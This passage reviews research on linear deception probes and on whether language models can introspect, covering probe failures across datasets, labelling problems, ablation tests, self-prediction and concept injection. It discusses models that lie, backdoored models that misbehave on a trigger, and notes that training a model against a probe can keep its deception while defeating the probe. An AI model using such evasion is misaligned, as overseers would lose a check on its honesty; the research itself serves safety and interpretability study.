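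A second 2026 paper, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes on datasets that differ in what makes a reply deceptive. Its training data, like Apollo's, paired identical replies with different system prompts. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset, where deception also depends on the context. On a role-play dataset, where deception depends on the reply's content, the best probe scored 0.706.

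Apollo's probe had reached 0.964 on the same role-play data with Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on contrasting instructions fell below chance on the same model when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the kind of deception and the size of the model, using four versions of Google's Gemma 3. One dataset contrasted instructions to answer factual questions honestly with instructions to answer them falsely. A second contained role-play that called for deception, and a third contained MASK examples in which the model's answer contradicted its apparent belief. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The table gives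 the results for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
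| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

On the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, which means it ranked honest answers above deceptive ones about 85% of the time. This is much further from chance than 0.460, and someone who knew about it could reverse the scores and have a fairly good detector. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a person wears prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual system receives as much information as before, but they reach left for an object on their right.

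A user could not easily have anticipated the reversal. The same recipe gave 0.753 on the 12B model, so someone who checked it there and then used it on the 27B model would have trusted readings that were mostly backwards. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the new dataset, in case the original layer was the problem, but this did not help on average.

Another of Kumar's results bears on whether a probe detects falsehood or the prompt that usually accompanies it. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe did equally well on these examples and on successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models Kumar examined. Its reading therefore did not depend on whether the answer was false.

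Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the type of prompt. The second explanation is simpler. The first requires the model to have intended to lie in nearly all the cases where it told the truth. This is possible if it was often mistaken about the facts, but it could also have told the truth because it ignored the instruction.

Kumar then had the models speak in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot. Probes trained on ordinary replies did badly on these, falling to chance on the largest model. But when the training data included four of the styles, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. This is encouraging because it shows a developer can widen the range of conditions over which a reading holds. However, honest and deceptive replies still came from different instructions in every style, so a probe that detected only the instruction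 could have improved as much.

Kumar ruled out one other explanation, that the probe was detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word, which lying might increase. The probe's scores were only moderately related to this uncertainty, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar's claim to have ruled out a single direction for deception is less convincing. Part of the argument is that probes limited to the direction in which activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five such directions scored above 0.90. But activations may vary most in a direction unrelated to deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, w, and Kumar's reached 0.998 or more on instructed lies. The failures in the table are better evidence because they show that a direction that works for one kind of deception may not work for another.

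### What the labels name

A probe can also score badly because the labels are wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

They compare some supposed examples of strategic deception to an opossum playing dead. The opossum misleads predators by instinct, without considering what they will believe. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may likewise be acting on a trained reflex. If so, the probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested on such models may have detected something other than strategic deception.

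Role-play raises a different problem. In one MASK example, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. It denies the breach, but surrounds the denial with descriptions of the guard's posture and gaze, as if writing a story. The model may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always complied.

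Some prompts may instead change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

Researchers who label known falsehoods instead of deception don't have to identify a model's motives, but they still have to identify its beliefs. Role-play also remains a problem, because it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as false. These doubts about the labels apply to good results as well as bad ones. A high AUROC shows that the probe's readings agree with the labels, but they could agree because both vary with the prompt.

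### Removing or correcting a direction

Agreement with labels is only part of what it would take to show that a model represents a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
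- Misrepresentation: it is possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks that different theories can share, rather than a complete definition of representation.

Probing tests the information criterion. A successful probe shows that the activations and the property share at least a certain amount of mutual information over the inputs tested, but not that the model uses that information. Baker and colleagues distinguish internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. They place linear decoding at the middle level.

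To test for use, a researcher can remove the information and see whether the model does worse. A simple way is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

With h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (0.5, 1, 2), w · h is 1 and w · w is 5.25. Subtracting w/5.25 from h gives h′, which is about (1.90, −1.19, 0.12), and w · h′ is 0. The probe's score is then the constant b, as it would be for any other activation with its component along w removed. The later layers then use h′ instead of h.

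Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of statements as true or false, but only 60% after the researcher removes the direction that a truth probe uses. If the removal changed nothing else, the model's judgements depended on that direction. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, that would mean the model either did not need the direction for this task or had the same information elsewhere.

Harding asks that an intervention make every plausible and successful probe for a property less certain, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract that property from an activation. Removing one direction is therefore not enough. The intervention should also barely change the outputs of probes for other properties.

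A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that the researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, while preserving other properties. If the model then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

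The same test could help distinguish a model's errors from a probe's. Suppose a model rejects a true statement, and a truth probe also classifies it as false. If raising the probe's score leads the model to accept the statement, the original activation probably misrepresented it. If the model still rejects it, the probed direction may have had little to do with the answer.

These interventions test how an activation affects what comes after it, so they do not by themselves show that the probe's label is right. In the earlier example of the conspiracy theorist, removing a direction for role-play might make the model drop the character and stop making false statements. An experimenter who counted only false statements could wrongly conclude she had found a direction for falsehood. She would also need to check whether the model still talked like a conspiracy theorist, and whether the removal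 affected lies it told without playing a role.

### What else an intervention changes

Harding's requirement that other properties stay the same is hard to meet. In one of Harding's examples, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children [...] at us". When a researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, the preference disappears. This doesn't by itself show that BERT used that information, because the removal may also have damaged its information about the sentence's structure.

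Such side effects occur whenever directions overlap, and the same is true when a researcher adds a vector. She can measure the effects on any property she has a probe for, but she cannot have a probe for every property the model might use. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate the ideal, so he treats representation as a matter of degree.

A model may also store the same information in more than one direction. The researcher can check for this by training a new probe after the removal, removing the direction it finds, and repeating until no linear probe succeeds. But each round removes more of the activation, which increases the risk of losing other properties.

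The altered activations may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. Suppose honest replies always score close to −3 and lies close to 3. Setting every score to 0 gives the later layers activations they have never had to handle, and the model may do worse for that reason rather than because it needed the information that was removed. Steering the model by adding a large multiple of w can cause the same problem. Copying the score from an honest reply to the same question keeps the score within its usual range, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

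When an intervention improves a model's answers, the effect is harder to dismiss as damage than when it makes them worse. Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the late layers, and the models became much better at questions involving negation, which careless damage would be unlikely to cause. Harding's correction test has the same advantage because it checks whether the answer improves.

### A gauge and its label

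Developers can fairly reply that no instrument works under all conditions. A gauge comes with a stated range, and developers could state one for a probe by listing the model, layer, types of prompt and kinds of deception they tested it on, along with its error rates. Probes often do extremely well within that range, and training them on varied data may widen it.

Researchers can also calibrate a probe's error rate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing truth probes and propose one that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method can return more than one verdict, and it uses labelled examples to ensure that the correct one is included at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It requires no theory of how the model works, but the guarantee holds on average over cases from the same population as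 the labelled examples, so it does not cover a new kind of prompt.

All of this is compatible with the criticism that a probe's label covers more than anyone has tested. An accurate label for one of Kumar's probes might be "reply under an instruction to lie, Gemma 3 27B, layer 27". Shortening this to "deception" encourages people to use the probe on another model or another kind of lie, where its readings may be backwards.

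A gauge's maker can also usually explain why it fails outside its range, whereas researchers have mostly found the limits of probes through unexpected failures in tests. Further training of the model can shift those limits, and training it against a probe can leave the model's deceptive behaviour intact while reducing the probe's performance to chance.

Spontaneous deception, which nobody prompted the model to produce, is the hardest case to cover. Kumar says that all existing benchmarks for deception probes, including Kumar's own, use system prompts to create the contrast between honesty and deception. To test a probe on spontaneous deception, researchers would need confirmed examples of it, and Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers lacked them.

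## Self-reports about traits and behaviour

A model's statement that it tends to take risks is useful if it is true, and researchers can often check it by watching what the model does. They disagree about what else is needed for such a statement to count as introspection. Their definitions differ mainly in how they allow a state to lead to a report, and in whether they require that no one else could have learned the same thing as easily.

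### Routes from a state to a report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a relatively undemanding definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Gemini, Google's language model, to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed steps from brainstorming to revision and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They don't count this as introspection, because the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

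Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear in a model's output. A model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature makes its text stranger, and the model can infer from that text that the temperature is probably high. They call this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the report.

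Lindsey's requirements of accuracy and grounding are close to this definition. A self-description learned in training, such as "a transformer-based language model", can be accurate without being grounded. He also requires internality, meaning that the state must influence the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written. Gemini does not meet this requirement when it infers its temperature from its own sentences.

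His remaining criterion is metacognitive representation. The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just put the state into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because of that inclination. The report is accurate and depends on the state through a process inside the model, but the model need not have registered anything about itself before producing the word. A better question is whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, because an inclination to say "love" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey grants that such questions provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

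### What an outsider could have found out

A report can depend on a state even when people could have learned the same thing as easily without the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is grounded, because a different body temperature would have led to a different report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer as easily.

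One proposed definition of introspection requires privileged self-access. Under this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it informs a model about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

To test the temperature example, they asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did when shown the same sentences. A report that is right only by chance does not meet even Comșa and Shanahan's definition,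 so this result is worse for the temperature example than a lack of privilege would be. However, Comșa and Shanahan had deliberately chosen an older Gemini model whose output varied more with temperature.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own state depends on what information and tools an outsider has. A model might have better access to its state than someone who sees only its text, but worse access than someone who can read its activations. A linear probe takes only one dot product to compute, so a good new probe could end a model's privileged access to a state without any change in the model. The receiver's knowledge and decoder therefore affect whether a self-report counts as introspection, as well as how much the receiver learns from a probe.

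Psychologists have made a similar comparison in people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people wrongly explained their own behaviour. For example, shoppers who compared articles of clothing laid out in a row chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

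In another experiment, people memorised words that could influence their later answers. Learning "ocean" and "moon", for instance, made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson asked the participants which words had affected their answers, and asked outside observers to guess the same thing. The observers' guesses did not correlate with the words' real effects, but they correlated strongly with the participants' own reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared theories about what influences people.

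The observers and participants did about equally badly. This is good evidence that the participants had no special access to the causes of their answers. It is weaker evidence about whether people have special access to other things, such as what they are currently thinking about. If both groups had usually been right, the participants' reports would have been informative, but observers could have provided the same information.

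### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used another model as the outside observer. They asked a model questions such as what the second character of its response to a certain prompt would be, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt separately to check its answer.

Untrained models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 70B and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples each of correct predictions about Llama. They also fine-tuned both models on correct predictions about GPT-4o. The first two rows of the table show the results on kinds of prompt that neither model had seen in this training.

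| What the models predicted | Accuracy about itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 70B's responses | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Features of GPT-4o's responses | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway Llama 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |

The advantage in the first two rows runs in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More data did not remove it, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The last row shows that a model can be fairly accurate about itself without having any advantage, in which case an outsider with the same training could replace the self-report.

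Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. This fine-tuning included no questions about the model itself, but where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Causal bypassing is a less likely explanation here than for a trait like boldness. It's hard to see how Claude's responses could have taught the model to predict the second letter of a word it would now choose, except by changing the processing that chose the word.

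Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then extracting the letter. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character, since they probably can't compose a long response before producing its first word.

Whether self-simulation is introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Self-simulation is grounded and internal, but it may not involve any representation of the model's own state. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares this sort of task to asking someone whether they would agree that Lincoln was the 14th president. They can answer by considering whether he was, without examining their beliefs.

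Self-simulation also fails a strict test of privileged access. An outsider who can run the model could give it the original prompt, which takes no more effort than asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this would be the practical way to learn what the model would do. Song and colleagues, who proposed the test, still cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access. That is reasonable if the outsider may study only the model's past behaviour, but they let the outsider prompt the model in their discussion of temperature.

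### A nearly identical observer

Llama may also predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can predict it because the two models differ, for instance in training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore wanted an observer with nearly the same knowledge as the model being predicted. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

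One experiment used pairs of sentences like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's internal preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Its reported preference is the difference between the log probabilities of its possible answers when asked which sentence is better. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its reported preferences should match its internal preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

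They found no such advantage. A model's reports correlated only weakly with its own internal preferences, never above 0.25. The reports correlated about as well with the preferences of models that differed only in their initial weights, and only about 0.03 less with those of models from unrelated families. A simpler task, choosing the better next word, gave the same result on four sets of 1,000 items. The models judged grammar well when asked, so they had understood the question, but their answers were not especially informative about the models themselves.

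Part of the analysis tested for a self-advantage beyond what the similarity between models would predict, which may be too strict a test. Suppose a model's reports were its own internal preferences plus random error, and correlated with those preferences at 0.20. They would correlate at 0.19 with the preferences of a near-twin whose similarity to the model was 0.95, and at 0.10 with those of a model whose similarity was 0.5. Each correlation is 0.20 times the similarity, so controlling for similarity would leave no extra effect for the model itself, even though its reports came from its own preferences. But the actual correlations with a model's own preferences were slightly lower than similarity predicted, which is still some evidence against introspection.

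These results are compatible with Binder's, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models in self-prediction, and Binder's models did poorly before they had that training. A model may compute something that it can't report until it is trained to.

### Describing a trait learned from examples

A model's description of its own general traits could save an outsider many tests, whereas its prediction of a single response is of little practical use because anyone can run the prompt. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed rewards or writing insecure code, without describing it. The models could then describe the behaviour with no examples in the conversation. Those trained to choose gambles, for instance, called themselves risk-seeking.

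Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. The experiments covered risk, insecure code, and a game in which the model learns to make another player say a target word without saying it itself. The researchers fine-tuned only a tiny adapter, a set of added weights, in one layer of each model. Afterwards the models described the trained behaviour in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the game's two target words.

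They then replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, added to the activations and optimised to make the desired answers more likely. The models' self-descriptions were about as accurate as before, at 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and each produced the other trait's self-description at most 22% of the time, so the vectors did not give the models a general ability to introspect.

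A fixed vector may also work in a very simple way. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Anything that inclines a model towards risk in its choices could also make it more likely to answer "risk", much as the stimulated model says "love".

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used traits that are harder to name in a single word. They taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. A condo that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height totals 72 − 32 = 40. A darker condo that scores 0.6 and 0.1 totals 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth prefers it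 if the other attributes are equal.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights the models had learned from 50 new choices per character, then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo can't explain the result.

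A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, or about 55% of the variation. Asking for a report takes less effort than collecting 50 choices, but a fair test of privileged access would compare the report with what an outsider could infer from a few choices collected with the same effort.

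### One change or two

All of these experiments instil a trait by training, so the same examples may have produced both the trait and the model's description of it. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility for Betley's experiments, and Song and colleagues suggest how it could happen. A model's original training text may already associate insecure code with statements about writing insecure code, in which case fine-tuning on the code would make the statements more likely too. Random weights make this explanation less plausible, since existing text is unlikely to link Macbeth to a dislike of high ceilings.

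The common-cause explanation has two versions with different consequences. In the first, causal bypassing, training separately changes the model's choices and how it describes itself. In the second, training makes a single change that the model uses both to choose and to describe itself.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* favours the single-change explanation and illustrates it with Spider-Man. A model writing his dialogue would have him praise justice when asked about virtues and turn down the Green Goblin's offer to rule the town together. It would draw both responses from what it knows about Spider-Man, without examining itself. Similarly, a model trained to take risks may have learned that the assistant it is playing likes risks, and use this to write both the assistant's choices and its self-descriptions, which the essay doesn't regard as introspection.

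But such a report can still be grounded. If the state is the stored information that the assistant likes risks, changing that information would change both the choices and the description. The essay's objection is that the model never represents the state as its own, which concerns metacognitive representation, not grounding. This lack may not matter to a user who wants to know how the model will act, because the description would still change with the trait.

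Neither version would count as introspection under Binder's definition, which excludes any fact that a stronger model could report after training on the same data. A stronger model trained on Macbeth's choices might well report his weights too.

### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined a model's internal workings to find out whether its choices and reports had a common source. They taught the character task to Qwen3 models of several sizes, again using adapters and training only on choices. Even small models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover accurate reports during training.

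In a tuned run of that model, the reports became accurate long after the choices did. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The two versions of the model therefore made similar choices but differed greatly in how well they described them.

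They then removed the adapter's weights a few layers at a time. The later version responded to this 5 to 6 layers earlier in the network, which suggests that it stored the preferences nearer the input. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can report preferences only if they are available early enough for the layers that put them into words. One result supports this: a 40-layer model that couldn't report accurately when they trained all its layers did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help.

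For their main test, they kept the two versions fixed and trained a small new adapter on each to learn one additional character. They selected 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later version reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of every adapter contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

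Atkinson and colleagues also tested these estimated contributions by intervening. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect remained on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. Because the same weights affected both choosing and reporting, this is better evidence than accurate reports alone that a single change underlies both, rather than two separate ones, at least in these models.

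The comparison has a weakness like the role-play problem with probes. Every accurate reporter was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so something else that changed in 2,000 steps of training could explain the difference in similarity. In another analysis, Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have more similar patterns, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

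A user also couldn't rely on the test to judge a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues caution that low similarity is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. An accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", their term for a model whose reports are true but come from a separate mechanism. They consider high similarity sufficient evidence of an accurate report, which seems too strong, because a model could use the same weights for both tasks and still translate them into the wrong numbers. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Those reports would be grounded but inaccurate if they shared a source with the choices.

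## Self-reports about injected states

Training a trait into a model takes hundreds or thousands of examples, any of which may also teach the model how to describe itself. Concept injection avoids this by changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or the wording of the question. The researcher chooses what to add, so she knows whether a report of it is true. Lindsey first published the method in October 2025, using Anthropic's Claude models, and other researchers have since tried it on models with public weights.

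### How concept injection works

The first step is to find a vector for a concept. Lindsey picked 50 words at random, such as "bread" and "secrecy", and prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each word. He recorded the activation just before the model's reply, then subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words. For "bread", the difference should represent bread and not requests in general.

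He then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Injecting a concept changes the model's activation h to h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.3, 0.5, 0) and α = 2, the result is (2.6, 0, 0.5). The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" in the prompt and continued at every later token, including those in the model's reply.

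The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. It then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to say yes, name the right concept and be coherent. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

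Lindsey ran the same prompt without injection, and in 100 such trials none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more agreeable, he also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and the model did not say yes more often.

### What Lindsey found

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

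At low strengths the model usually failed to detect the injection. At high strengths the concept dominated the reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept before remarking that this was odd. In one case the model denied the injection in a reply that showed its influence: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

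Other Claude models did worse, and their success had little to do with their general ability. Models with only pretraining gave so many false alarms that none did better than chance, and some variants trained not to refuse requests also gave many.

A success rate of 20% with no false alarms makes a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model says yes in 10 of those 50 and no in the other 90 trials. Every "yes" is then correct, but 40 of the 90 "no" answers are wrong, so a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. On average, an answer carries about 0.11 bits of information out of a possible 1.

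Even a "yes" is conclusive only if the false-alarm rate is zero. A model with a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 37% of the time, and if injections were rare enough, most of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

### Other routes to a "yes"

A report that matches an injection could still be a case of causal bypassing, but Morris and Plunkett, who named the problem, thought the "yes" was fairly safe from it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see how it could lead the model to report one unless the model had registered the change. They did not think naming the concept was as safe, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply and the name could come straight from the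 vector.

A commenter replied that the "yes" could come from the vector too. A vector that makes the model more likely to write about bread would also favor "Yes, I detect an injected thought", which leads naturally to "about bread", over "No, I don't detect anything", which leaves little room for it. On this view, the model could say yes whether or not it had noticed anything.

Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up bread whether or not it reported detecting a concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%, so the result rules out a collapse in detection but not a fall by half.

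Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, tested two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. One of their prompts rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms. This is better evidence against the commenter's explanation, because answering "yes" no longer allowed the model to discuss the injected concept, such as bread.

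Injection may also make a model say yes to a particular type of question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Like Lindsey, they found little general tendency to say yes. But when they kept the wording about injected thoughts and asked whether another model had received one, the model answered "yes" at many layers as often as it did when asked about itself.

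They therefore concentrated on layers where this did not happen. Even there, with an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. It also said yes in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. But the comparison also means that a raw detection rate can include a good deal of bias, even when a model never gives a false alarm on unmodified trials.

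### Removing the vector before the answer

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still acting on the model while it wrote its answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it before asking the question. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a two-turn conversation and injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn, which consisted of a fixed message and a fixed reply. A language model stores information about earlier tokens and uses it when processing later ones, so traces of the injection remained in the stored information. The first turn's text was identical with and without the injection, and the model had written none of it, so it could not infer the injection from odd wording.

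They then measured the probability that the next word after "The answer is" would be "yes". When the prompt only described the experiment, an injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The model's answers to obvious questions barely shifted, and the result barely changed when random noise replaced the concept vector. But answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. The largest shift for the injection question was 39.1 points, so uncertainty could explain part of it but perhaps not all.

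Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar test on Qwen3 235B, stopping the injection at the end of the question. The model still detected injections about as often, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. If every "yes" had been a lead-up to mentioning the concept, both rates should have fallen. However, a model could form a plan to mention the concept before the injection stops and then fail to carry it out, so this result weakens the commenter's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

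These experiments are evidence that the model's answer depends on some disturbance inside the model. The evidence is strongest for prompts that describe the experiment, and for injection layers and strengths that were chosen because detection worked there.

### Detecting a disturbance without naming it

When Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were generally more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected, and were not evidently related to them in meaning. A model with imprecise access to the content would more plausibly name a related concept, such as "milk" for "bread".

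Detection and naming also differ in timing. With injections at layer 35, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, and correct names after about 43. The model had often already said "yes" with its first word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual, then guesses what it is, and names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes it away from its default guess.

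They found a further difference by replacing "Ok", the model's fixed acknowledgement of the instructions, with the concept they were about to inject. This hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the odd reply "Bread" never led either model to claim it had detected a thought.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list, which they shuffled between trials. With the best prompt, the model's choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of 3.17. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

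The researchers read these choices from layer 62 of 64, not from the model's actual answers. They used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into word probabilities as if it came from the final layer. The information then dropped before reaching the output. This kind of reading is closer to a probe's than to a self-report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that it shows that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognizes them. The content reading was best under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

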